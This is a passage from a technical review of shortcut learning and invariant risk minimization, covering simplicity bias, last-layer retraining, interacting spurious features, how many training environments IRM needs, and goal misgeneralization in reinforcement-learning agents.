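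Both features could be read perfectly from the last hidden layer under either optimizer, so the choice of optimizer changed how much the network relied on each feature, not whether it learned them. The comparison across pixel brightness is weaker because it uses the best accuracy each network reached, at any point in training, when tested on images without the pixel. A developer who didn't know about the pixel could not have identified that point.

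The bias of SGD also helped when several tasks shared a structure. The researchers trained small Transformers to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers, but left steps of −2 out of the training data. A network trained with SGD handled steps of −2 nearly as well as the steps of 2 it had seen, and one trained with Muon did not. Networks trained with SGD lost this ability when the researchers switched to the cross-entropy loss, or added layer normalization or MLP layers. All of these are standard in language models, so this example may have little bearing on large models.

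### Features that settle only part of the label

In most of these experiments, one feature alone could give a fairly accurate prediction. A feature can also narrow down the possible labels without determining the correct one. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) built such a dataset by joining digits to photographs, with four labels: automobile, truck, cat and dog. The photograph always determined the label. One digit appeared only with automobiles and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs.

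The trained network worked like a decision tree, using the digit to narrow the choice to two labels and then the photograph to tell vehicles from animals. Du tested it on every combination of digit and photograph. When the digit was the one paired with automobiles and cats, the network chose one of those two labels 99.7% of the time. When that digit appeared with a dog, it chose "cat" 99% of the time.

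| Network | Correct label | Correct as vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on joined images | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| Same, last layer retrained on the test mix | 68.1% | 97.6% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.8% | 98.3% |

The first network could be right only when the digit and photograph matched, which was half the time. Retraining its last layer recovered some, but not all, of the information that distinguishes cats from dogs or cars from trucks, so the earlier layers had probably lost some of it.

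When Du instead made the digit determine the label and paired each kind of photograph with several digits, the network followed the digit 99.2% of the time and ignored the photograph. So the network used the complex feature only when the simple one did not settle the label. The compression account gives the same result. If the digit leaves two equally likely labels, encoding the label takes one extra bit per example, so a feature that resolves the choice soon saves more bits than it takes to describe. If the digit already rules out either cats or dogs, a feature that tells them apart saves no bits.

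Du warns that such a clear hierarchy may be hard to find outside synthetic data. Even so, the result undermines a simple reading of "few features", because a network trained on a task with many classes could rely on many shortcuts, each narrowing down the possible classes in a different part of the data.

### Network or training setup

The number of features a network uses depends mostly on its training setup. The most direct evidence is Marty and colleagues' watermark test, which kept the MLPs' architecture and optimizer the same. When only the amount of data increased, the MLPs went from relying on the digit to combining a colour with 100 memorized patterns.

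The order in which networks learn features depends more on the networks themselves. Transformers are biased towards low-sensitivity functions before any training. On the same data, SGD and Muon can both learn two features but rely on different ones. The order also depends on the optimizer and on how strongly each feature appears in the input.

Changing the setup to make networks use more features has so far worked mainly on small problems. Yunis tried several ways of making the language models in an ensemble learn different things. On text from a different distribution from the training text, none of these ensembles did better than an ordinary one, whose members differed only by chance.

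In large models, the huge training sets and the optimizers should increase the number of features used, but the Transformer architecture favours simpler rules. No experiment described here tests these conditions together at that scale, so how many features such models use is an open question.

The first premise of the reply to the environment theorem, that a network relies on only a few predictive features, may therefore be true for one data set and training procedure and false for another. It is most plausible when a few simple features explain almost all of the label and there is too little data to make complex ones worth learning. Adding photographs from the same archives could make it false, because they would make more spurious features worth learning without providing a new environment that rules them out.

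## What networks turn to when the first shortcut stops working

The reply's third premise is that developers need to exclude only the spurious features a network relies on. But excluding a feature requires retraining, and the new network may rely on a feature that the first one did not use. If that is the core feature, a developer can stop after a few exclusions, but if it is another spurious feature, the list of exclusions keeps growing.

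The answer depends partly on which features the first network represents in its internal layers without relying on them.

### Separate neurons for core and spurious features

Qiu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on bit strings, with new examples at every step. In one experiment, the label was the parity of 10 core bits, and the parity of 4 other bits agreed with it 90% of the time. The network learned the spurious parity first. Some neurons then kept large weights on the spurious bits, while others gradually shifted their weight to the core bits.

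The network learns the core feature late because of gradient starvation. If the spurious feature agrees with the label with probability λ, and the spurious neurons make the best use of it, the gradient on the core weights drops to 4λ(1 − λ) times its normal size. This is 36% for λ = 0.9 and about 4% for λ = 0.99. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, given unlimited data.

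The network did not discard the spurious feature afterwards. With λ around 0.6, the feature faded as the network came to rely on the core feature, but with a high λ it stayed readable and kept its weight in the last layer. Similarly, in the two-feature model with α = 0.9, the spurious contribution levelled off at about 1.1 instead of returning to zero.

In this study, the network learned the core feature next without anyone excluding anything. This is weak support for the reply, because the data had only one spurious feature, which left nothing but the core feature to learn.

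The study also found that the first shortcut is hard to exclude when both features are staircases. In that case, the network learned them at the same time. Just Train Twice and SPARE both use the behaviour of a briefly trained network to find exceptions to the shortcut. Here the examples they picked overlapped poorly with the true exceptions, and training on them did not improve accuracy on the worst group.

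### Retraining only the last layer

If a network already represents the core feature, changing how the last layer weighs its inputs might be enough. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-50. The network was trained on a version of the training set in which every bird appeared on its usual background, and it scored only 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images. With plain grey test backgrounds, it scored 94.0%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds alone.

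Their method, deep feature reweighting, replaces only the network's last layer, fitting a new one by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which every group is equally common. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which needs group labels for the whole training set.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
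|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that most of group DRO's advantage comes from the last layer. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 90.6% and ordinary training 68.8%. After they retrained the last layer of both models, group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%.

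These results suggest that networks already represent the core feature when the shortcut stops working. For Waterbirds, however, much of that feature came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds, trained only a new last layer on balanced data, and reached 88.2%. Fine-tuning the whole network on Waterbirds before retraining the last layer raised this to only 92.9%. For a larger network with more pretraining, the same step raised the result from 94.0% to 94.3%. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning, and they found that networks starting from random weights were not competitive on it.

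Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20 on pairs of joined images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the shortcut and the other image as the core feature. When the digit always matched the label, the network got every image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still recover the core feature if the other image showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it showed a car or truck. When the digit matched the label only 99% of the time, a new last layer recovered the core feature for all three kinds of image.

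*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a harder case, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. The images carried four shortcuts (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), each matching the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on similar images and 0% on the worst group. Retraining the last layer on images with all four shortcuts randomized raised worst-group accuracy to only 19.0%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%. Alavi concludes that the first network had never represented the animals. All four shortcuts should fail together in only about six images per million, and the training set had 8,000 images, so training put almost no pressure on the network to learn what a cat looks like.

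### Why simple features dominate the last layer

A network that represents both a simple and a complex feature tends to give more weight to the simple one. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) attributes this to feature replication, in which the layers before the last one contain many copies of the simple feature and fewer of the complex one. The last layer then learns the maximum-margin classifier on those inputs, and the copies of the simple feature together get more weight.

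Suppose nine units each encode the background as +1 or −1, one unit encodes the bird's shape in the same way, and both features match the label on every training image. The maximum-margin classifier gives all ten units the same weight, so the background supplies 90% of the output. When the background doesn't match the bird, the classifier gets the label wrong. Nine copies at equal weight have the same effect as one copy at three times the scale, so a network can make a feature more available to its last layer by replicating it.

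This account fits the success of last-layer retraining, since new weights can cancel the copies. It also fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that retraining the last layer worked mainly by shrinking the weights on the spurious neurons. But there are other possible causes. In the linear networks that Lim and colleagues analysed, a common shortcut keeps a larger final weight simply because more of the data contains it.

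### Erasing a feature and training again

Another way to find the next feature is to remove the first one from the network and see what the network learns instead. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, attached a small auxiliary network to a middle layer and trained it to predict the label from that layer's output. Every so often they froze the auxiliary network and adjusted the layers before it until its predictions were uniform across the classes. This erases the features that are easy to use early in the network, so the later layers have to use what remains.

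On images that joined handwritten digits to cars and trucks, the method suppressed the digit and made the vehicle easier to decode from the network's higher layers. The next feature the network used was therefore the core one, but this data again had only two features. The gains were smaller on photographs with no labelled shortcuts. Accuracy rose by 3.2% relative to the best competing method on human-action images whose backgrounds differ between training and test, and by about 11% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong.

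Tiwari and Shenoy used validation error to choose how strongly to erase and where. This matters because, as they point out, the simplest feature is sometimes the best one, and erasing it would then make the network worse.

Morwani and colleagues removed directions instead of features. They projected the first classifier head's directions out of the data and then trained a second head, which was almost as accurate as the first on Waterbirds. Neither head's accuracy shows whether it used the bird or the background.

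Projection may not even exclude the first shortcut. If a network carries several noisy copies of the background, removing three directions can leave enough copies to rebuild the background. Morwani and colleagues wanted an ensemble that withstands random noise, for which any second source of information is enough, but the reply to the environment theorem requires the right one.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

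An experiment with only one shortcut cannot show a network moving to another, so Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars images, which contain two, for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. In the training images, the background and the object beside the car each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, exactly one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

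They measured reliance by how much less accurate a network is on cars with an unusual background, an unusual object or both than on the training mix. In the table, group DRO and last-layer retraining use labels for one shortcut or both.

| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
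| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last layer retrained, background labels | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last layer retrained, object labels | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last layer retrained, both labels | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Group DRO with background labels cut the loss on unusual backgrounds by about 11 points but more than doubled the loss on unusual objects. With object labels, the loss on unusual objects fell and the loss on unusual backgrounds rose. This is the clearest evidence that the next feature a network uses can also be spurious. But excluding one shortcut still helped where the network did worst, since the loss on cars with both cues unusual fell in every case (last column).

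Last-layer retraining did poorly here even with labels for both shortcuts. That may be due to how Li and colleagues applied it, since Alavi later got 86.9% worst-group accuracy with it on UrbanCars. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that retraining on held-out data works much better than reusing the training set.

Methods that don't use shortcut labels did no better, because the network learns the shortcuts at different times. After one epoch of ordinary training, its predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of balanced validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. A method that treats the earliest feature as the shortcut therefore identifies one or the other, depending on when in training it is applied.

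Li and colleagues also found a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they overlaid a similar watermark on every validation image, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but it increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from a 30-point gain to a 36-point gain. Retraining on images with altered backgrounds also increased this effect.

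This evidence is thin, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class and a six-point difference within one class is three images. Across all 50,000 images, the drop in accuracy from the watermark barely changed (25.4 points before, 25.9 with altered textures and 25.0 with altered backgrounds).

Li and colleagues propose training a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and combining the layers according to which alteration a test image seems to have. On UrbanCars, this method left losses of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It requires knowing in advance which kinds of shortcut exist. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual tests have the same limitation, since they check that a model avoids known shortcuts but not that it uses anything meaningful.

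### Lost support or new reliance

Li and colleagues describe the effect as one shortcut being amplified when another is reduced. In Alavi's analysis, the second shortcut is no stronger than before. The analysis uses a linear classifier trained on unlimited data, with features that are independent given the label. Each feature contributes its log-odds, and the classifier adds these contributions. To exclude a shortcut, the developer replaces it at random in every training image and keeps the label, which reduces that shortcut's contribution to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

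Suppose the car's shape has a vote of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. The table gives the total vote for the correct label when the shape is informative, so a negative total means the network predicts the wrong label.

| Test pictures | Nothing excluded | Background excluded | Object excluded | Both excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual background | 1.5 | 4.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Unusual object | 2.5 | −0.5 | 5 | 2 |
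| Both unusual | −3.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 2 |

With nothing excluded, the classifier gets cars with an unusual object right because the background outweighs the object. When the background is excluded, the classifier starts to make mistakes on those cars, even though its weight on the object is unchanged. Worst-group accuracy, the smallest number in each column, rises with every exclusion. Alavi proves that, in general, it never falls as a developer excludes more shortcuts, though accuracy on particular groups can.

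On this account, the network was using the object all along, rather than turning to it once the background stopped working. The background had masked the object's effect. A developer who tested the first network only on pictures with one unusual cue would have underestimated how many shortcuts they needed to exclude.

Alavi tested the rule on the cats and dogs, training networks with every combination of the four shortcuts excluded. The rule correctly predicted the direction of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy. When an excluded shortcut had been helping and a remaining one was misleading, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. The rule wrongly predicted no change for groups whose misleading shortcuts were all excluded. Their accuracy fell by 8.5 points because the aligned shortcuts had been helping the network classify animals it could not otherwise recognise.

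The effects of several shortcuts may not simply add up. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing shortcut reliance in Transformers, suggests that combining a strong shortcut with a weak one can make a model rely less on the strong one, but leaves open how shortcuts interact. Language models do encounter several shortcuts at once. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists six kinds that a model can pick up from the examples in a single prompt, including particular words, position and writing style, and reports that larger models are more prone to them.

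The additive rule also describes networks that already use every feature to some degree. It does not fit the networks of Shah and colleagues, which learned the slabs only when the linear feature was absent, so the slabs were a newly learned feature.

### When the core feature wins

In Alavi's model, the classifier gets every group right once the core feature's vote exceeds the combined votes of the remaining shortcuts. The strength of the core feature relative to those shortcuts then explains both kinds of outcome in this section.

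In the cat and dog images, the core feature, the animal itself, is weak. A network trained without usable shortcuts reaches about 73% accuracy, which corresponds to a vote of about 1.0, while each shortcut has a vote of about 2.9. A single remaining shortcut is enough to outweigh the animal, so the network keeps relying on a spurious feature until every shortcut is excluded.

The core feature, the bird's appearance, is strong in a version of Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-50. Alavi added a second shortcut alongside the background, a semi-transparent watermark that matched the label 90% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with ordinary training, 93.4% when only the background was excluded, 85.8% when only the watermark was excluded, and 98.2% when both were excluded. Without the background's help, accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, but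 the network still classified most of these birds by their appearance.

Errors made while removing one shortcut can lead a network to rely on another. Alavi removed the background shortcut by pasting in new backgrounds, and in 5% of the edited images also replaced the bird with one of the other class without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%. On test images with a swapped bird, the share that the network classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%, because the wrong labels had made the bird a less reliable cue than the watermark.

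Networks use the core feature even less when more shortcuts are available. Alavi added four shortcuts to the cat and dog images, for a total of eight, and excluded only the original four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where some of the new shortcuts were misleading. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and improved in none.

The eight shortcuts also made one another harder to detect. Randomizing any one of them rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, a test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts. A test that measured the change in the network's raw outputs found all eight.

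## Whether relying on few features reduces the number of environments needed

A network that relies on only a few spurious features may still need many environments to stop relying on them. The linear theorem describes the best solution to the IRM objective, whereas simplicity bias describes which features ordinary training (ERM) learns first. A network that uses only three of its 1,000 spurious features during ordinary training might start to use some of the others once IRM penalizes those three.

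### When a smaller count is justified

Suppose that a network can use only the core features and k particular spurious features, however it is trained. The other spurious features then don't affect its output, and removing them from the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues gives the same model with a spurious dimension of k. Their theorem therefore applies with k in place of d_e, so the network needs only k + 1 environments, as long as these vary the k features in independent ways.

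The assumption that nothing could make the network use the rest is doubtful. The evidence that networks use few features comes from ordinary training, which puts no pressure on a network to abandon a feature that works, whereas IRM does. The exact IRM constraint is hard to handle because it contains its own optimization problem, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. For each environment, they calculate how fast the loss would change if all the network's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. They square this rate, multiply it by a weight λ and add it to the ordinary loss.

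With λ = 0, this is ERM. With a large λ, using a feature whose best weight differs between environments adds more to the penalty than it takes off the training loss, but using a blend of features with the same best weight in every environment adds no penalty. The penalty therefore discourages the network's usual shortcuts but not blends that look stable.

### A count with 1,000 spurious features

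If the spurious dimension is 1,000 and a network uses three spurious features after ordinary training, four environments are enough as long as the network never uses any other spurious feature.

If a new shortcut replaces each one that the developer excludes, the number of environments needed depends on how the environments differ. A developer who looks for shortcuts one at a time might collect one environment per shortcut, in which only that feature changes. The developer would start with one environment, add three to exclude the original three features, and add another for each replacement. If the network began to rely on the core feature after 20 replacements, the total would be 24. If it used the other 997 spurious features first, the total would be 1,001, although the network never used more than three at a time.

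Environments from real sources usually change many features at once, which helps. Suppose the strengths of all 1,000 features vary independently across four environments. Any three features then give four equations (one per environment) in four unknowns (three weights and t), and barring coincidence the only solution is zero. The four environments therefore exclude all 166 million possible trios, including those the network has not yet used. But four features give five unknowns, so some combination of them always passes, and a network could avoid exclusion by using a fourth feature.

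If the optimizer reaches the IRM optimum, the network's initial preference for a few features does not change the number of environments needed. With four environments, the representation in Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof keeps 997 independent combinations of spurious features, and removing all of them takes 1,001 environments.

| Assumption | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| The network never uses a fourth spurious feature | 4 |
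| A new shortcut replaces each excluded one, and each environment changes one feature | 4, plus 1 per replacement, up to 1,001 |
| A new shortcut replaces each excluded one, each environment changes every feature, and the network uses at most three at a time | 4 |
| The optimizer reaches the IRM optimum | 1,001 |

These are minimum counts for unlimited data and an exact constraint. If a penalty replaces the constraint, features that almost satisfy it can also be used. Suppose that each feature's strength in each environment is a random number between 0 and 1. With two environments, about ten of the 1,000 features would have strengths that differ by less than 0.005 between the environments, and the penalty on them would be tiny. With a third environment, fewer than one feature on average would have all its strengths that close together. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution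 Extrapolation* (2025) presents a theorem about the same weakness, showing that when the training environments are very similar and spurious features give a low training loss, the penalty can be small in training but large in new environments.

### An environment where no spurious feature predicts the label

A developer could avoid the need for many environments by collecting one in which every spurious feature is unrelated to the label. In the model, the mean of the spurious features is zero in that environment. The constraint p·μ_e = t·σ_e² then requires t to be zero, so every blend that satisfies the constraint has p·μ_e = 0 in the other environments too and predicts nothing. If the spread of the spurious features is the same everywhere, this environment and one ordinary environment are enough for IRM, for any d_e. With enough data, ordinary training on the new environment alone would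 also produce the core-only predictor, because no other feature would carry information about the label.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, assume that a similar environment exists among all those that could occur. In it, the core features contain all the information the input has about the label. Under this assumption, they prove that the predictor that uses only core features has the smallest worst-case error. The proof requires only that such an environment exists, but a developer would also need data from it.

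A developer could list all the spurious features and randomize each of them, but any feature missing from the list would still be correlated with the label. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, the network still depended on the others after four were randomized. Alternatively, the developer could identify the core feature in every example and randomize everything else, for instance by cutting out each bird and pasting it onto a random landscape. That requires a reliable way to find the bird, which is much of what the network is supposed to learn.

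*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* could use the first route because its data were synthetic and the spurious columns were known. It shuffled those columns between examples and trained a model in the ordinary way. The model made no errors on classification problems where IRM and every other method the paper tested did badly.

### Whether gradient descent would find a purely spurious predictor

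Below the theorem's threshold, the IRM objective can even rank a predictor that ignores the core features above the core-only one, as it did with the lake and marsh archives. Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition for this compares strengths, where the strength of a feature or blend is the distance of its class means from zero, divided by its spread. The stable blend alone is more accurate than the core features alone in any environment where it is the stronger of the two. (There is also a mild condition on how balanced the classes are.)

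For example, suppose the core feature has a strength of 1, which gives 84.1% accuracy, and each of 1,000 spurious features has a strength of 0.2 in every environment. If the signs of the spurious features differ between environments so that the environment means are at right angles to each other, the stable blend has a strength of √(40/E).

| Training environments | Strength of the blend | Accuracy of the blend alone |
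|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 97.7% |
| 40 | 1.0 | 84.1% |
| 160 | 0.5 | 69.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 57.9% |

With fewer than 40 environments, the purely spurious predictor beats the core feature. With more, it adds a little accuracy when combined with the core feature, up to 1,000 environments, where the combination scores 84.6%. But in a new environment whose mean has the same length and points directly against the blend, the combination would be right only about 40% of the time.

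A network that could use only three of these features would pose no danger, because three features of strength 0.2 give at most 63.5% accuracy. But simplicity bias does not limit a network to three features. Each feature is linear, and a weighted sum of linear features is also linear. By the measure of Shah and colleagues, a weighted sum of 1,000 features is therefore as simple as any one of them.

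Gradient descent also finds the blend in its first update. As in the two-feature model, this update depends on each feature's average association with the label, so the spurious weights move along the average of the environment means. When those means have equal length and are at right angles, their average points exactly along the stable blend. In the lake and marsh archives, this average is (1, 1), the sum of blueness and reeds that satisfied the IRM constraint.

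Simplicity bias therefore protects a network only from spurious features that are more complex than the ones it already uses. The k in the smaller count has to include every spurious direction that is about as simple as the features in use, even if each direction is too weak for a scrambling test to detect. If the scenery in a set of photographs varies in 100 directions, all linear in the network's inputs, the number of environments needed is still 101.

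### A predictor that behaves well only near its training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues also studied representations that need not be linear, and in that case there is no threshold for the number of environments. They prove that a bad solution exists by constructing one. For each class in each training environment, they draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features, large enough to contain almost all of that group's examples. The representation passes on only the core features inside the balls but everything outside them, where the classifier uses the spurious features just as ERM would.

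With 1,000 spurious features of variance 1, a typical example lies about 32 units from the mean of its group. If the balls have a radius of about 39, fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside them, so on the training data this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the core-only one and its penalty is close to zero. But in a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls. If the spurious correlations there are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of examples. Another training environment just adds more balls, which helps only if they nearly cover the whole space.

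Simplicity bias supports the reply here. To behave this way, a network would have to measure distances from many centres in 1,000 dimensions and switch between two rules. The core-only predictor is much simpler and has practically the same training loss, so gradient descent is very unlikely to learn the switch. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) adds that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. Marty and colleagues' networks did memorize 100 watermark patterns that identified the environment, but those patterns improved predictions on a large share of the training examples.

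The theorem still leaves a gap in the reply, because two predictors that agree on all the training data can behave differently elsewhere, and the IRM objective does not favor the better one. An actual network also tends to learn the spurious features first and then has to unlearn them under IRM. It might unlearn them everywhere or only for inputs like its training data, and the theorem does not determine which.

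Proofs that IRM succeeds with non-linear data require more environments. Ahuja and colleagues analyse labels that depend on the core features through a polynomial of degree p. Their guarantee holds when the number of environments grows as n^p, where n is the dimension of the input. For n = 1,000 and p = 2, that is on the order of a million environments, though fewer might be enough.

### Why two environments are often enough

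Arjovsky and colleagues called their linear requirement pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. In one experiment, a network had to tell low digits from high ones in a two-class version of Colored MNIST. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Test accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary training, 66.9% with IRM, and 73.0% for a network that saw only grey images.

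They suggested that this happens because, in some problems, a representation can have the same relation to the label in two different environments only if it extracts the core feature. They did not attribute it to simplicity bias. In the dialogue that closes their paper, they describe simplicity as a danger, because spurious correlations are often easier to detect than the real phenomenon.

Colored MNIST is consistent with the linear theorem, because it has one spurious feature, for which the theorem requires two environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* also reports a more surprising experiment, in which IRM recovered the core weights far more accurately than ordinary training despite ten spurious dimensions and only three environments. A likely reason is that the environments differed only in a noise level, which changed all ten spurious features together, so two or three environments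 could expose the variation.

Kamath and colleagues proved a result that fits this explanation. When the sets of possible inputs and labels are finite and the environments vary smoothly (in a precise sense) with some parameters, two environments are almost always enough to rule out every representation that is not truly invariant. This is because there are only finitely many ways to group a finite set of inputs, and each spurious grouping fails in all but a few coincidental pairs of environments. With continuous features, there are infinitely many possible blends, and the linear theorem shows that one of them can fit whatever environments the developer has collected.

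Their result also requires the full version of IRM, in which no function of the network's output could lower the loss in any environment. The practical version checks only whether rescaling the output would lower it, and that can fail with a single spurious feature. In one example, the core feature is wrong 10% of the time, and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. When colour is wrong 90% of the time, the predictors have these squared losses:

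| Predictor | Loss in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Full IRM (core feature only) | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM | 0.38 |
| Always answering zero | 0.50 |

Practical IRM does worse than ordinary training because it relies on colour even more. Adding environments in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change the predictor it selects, however many are added. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the corresponding images, practical IRM did about as badly as ordinary training.

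Even when two environments determine the core feature, finding it can take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with two environments and one unstable feature, in which the core feature is a combination of a few inputs hidden among many. An exhaustive search finds it from a manageable amount of data, but any fast algorithm that came close to finding it would also solve a search problem that they assume to be intractable. The result depends on that assumption and concerns the worst case, but under those conditions a learner can have few shortcuts and enough environments and still miss the core feature.

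For better-behaved problems, Zhou and colleagues estimate how many examples per environment are needed to identify the core features. This number is proportional to 1/(E·γ²), where E is the number of environments and γ is the largest difference between environments in the strength of any one spurious feature. Doubling E halves the examples needed in each environment, and doubling γ cuts them to a quarter. The estimate assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction.

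### Three environments and a growing number of spurious features

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* contains the most direct test of how many environments are needed. The researchers trained linear models on three small problems, each with five core features, five spurious features and three environments. At test time they shuffled the spurious features, so only the core features still predicted the label.

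| Problem | Ordinary training | IRM | Training on shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a number from its causes and effects (squared error) | 13.36 | 11.15 | 10.42 |
| Cows and camels (error rate) | 42% | 45% | 0% |
| Small core margin (error rate) | 48% | 49% | 0% |

In the first problem, the spurious features are the effects of the number, and the environments again differ in a single noise level. IRM came close to the best possible error, and adding spurious features did not make it worse.

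The third problem almost exactly matches the linear theorem's model, because each environment has its own random mean for the spurious features. With three environments, IRM did no better than guessing, and every method got worse as the researchers added spurious features. When they kept five spurious features and increased the number of environments from two to ten, IRM approached the best possible result at about six environments, which is d_e + 1.

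The second problem fails for a different reason. All five background features depend on whether the scene shows grass or sand, so they vary together and the count should be low. But the three environments are very similar, with the background matching the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time. The core features are also a hundredth the size of the background features, which makes them much less available. IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training.

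The number of environments given by the linear theorem is therefore accurate when the spurious features vary independently, too high when they vary together, and too low when the core feature is hard to reach. None of these tests shows whether a preference for a few simple features reduces the number needed, because the spurious features within each problem are all equally simple and a linear model can use all of them.

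### Two environments and one shortcut in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, with two training environments and one artificial shortcut at a time. They created the shortcuts in three ways:

- They inserted neutral words such as "moon" and "sun" throughout a text according to its label. The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
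- They let a hidden factor influence both the label and an inserted cue.
- They selected texts so that some property of them usually matched the label.

They reversed the relation between the shortcut and the label in the test texts. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of text and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On book reviews with inserted words, for example, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. But IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on texts like those in training. IRM often helped even when the two environments differed only slightly, and it tended to help more as the difference grew.

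Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight based on accuracy on reversed texts, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut could not do. The results for the hidden factor are also less certain than the rest, because an appendix table comparing penalty weights shows ordinary training ahead of IRM in all of those settings.

The study provides little evidence for or against the reply to the environment theorem, because each data set had one artificial shortcut, and the theorem requires two environments for one spurious feature. The language model, DistilBERT, was also frozen. It turned each text into 768 numbers, and training changed only a linear classifier on top, so the model could not learn a new feature to replace the shortcut.

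In a more natural test, the shortcut for predicting a person's profession from a short biography was gender, which was right 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy on biographies with the reverse pattern from 43.4% to 78.8%. Gender can show up in many words of a biography, including pronouns and first names, but two environments could be enough for all these cues because they change together.

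A third test used film reviews in which one actor's name went with praise and another's with criticism. Misleading names lowered accuracy by 18.6 points under ordinary training and by 4.9 under IRM with a strong penalty. But the penalty also lowered overall accuracy on the test reviews, from 73.9% to 70.4%.

### Agents that learned to run to the end of the level

A few varied examples had a large effect in one case from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end, although they still avoided enemies and obstacles.

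The game generates its levels at random, so the agents had already seen a great variety of them, but this did not help because the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably, and randomizing a larger share of levels helped more. The 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. The agent then went for the coin wherever it was.

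A level with a randomly placed coin breaks several shortcuts at once, including "move right", "go to the end" and "go to the wall". The 2% of varied levels therefore acted like a small sample from an environment where no position predicts the reward. Langosco and colleagues had to know that position was the shortcut before they could create these levels.

The share of varied levels needed also depends on the task. In a maze game, agents learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese always was. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, perhaps because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

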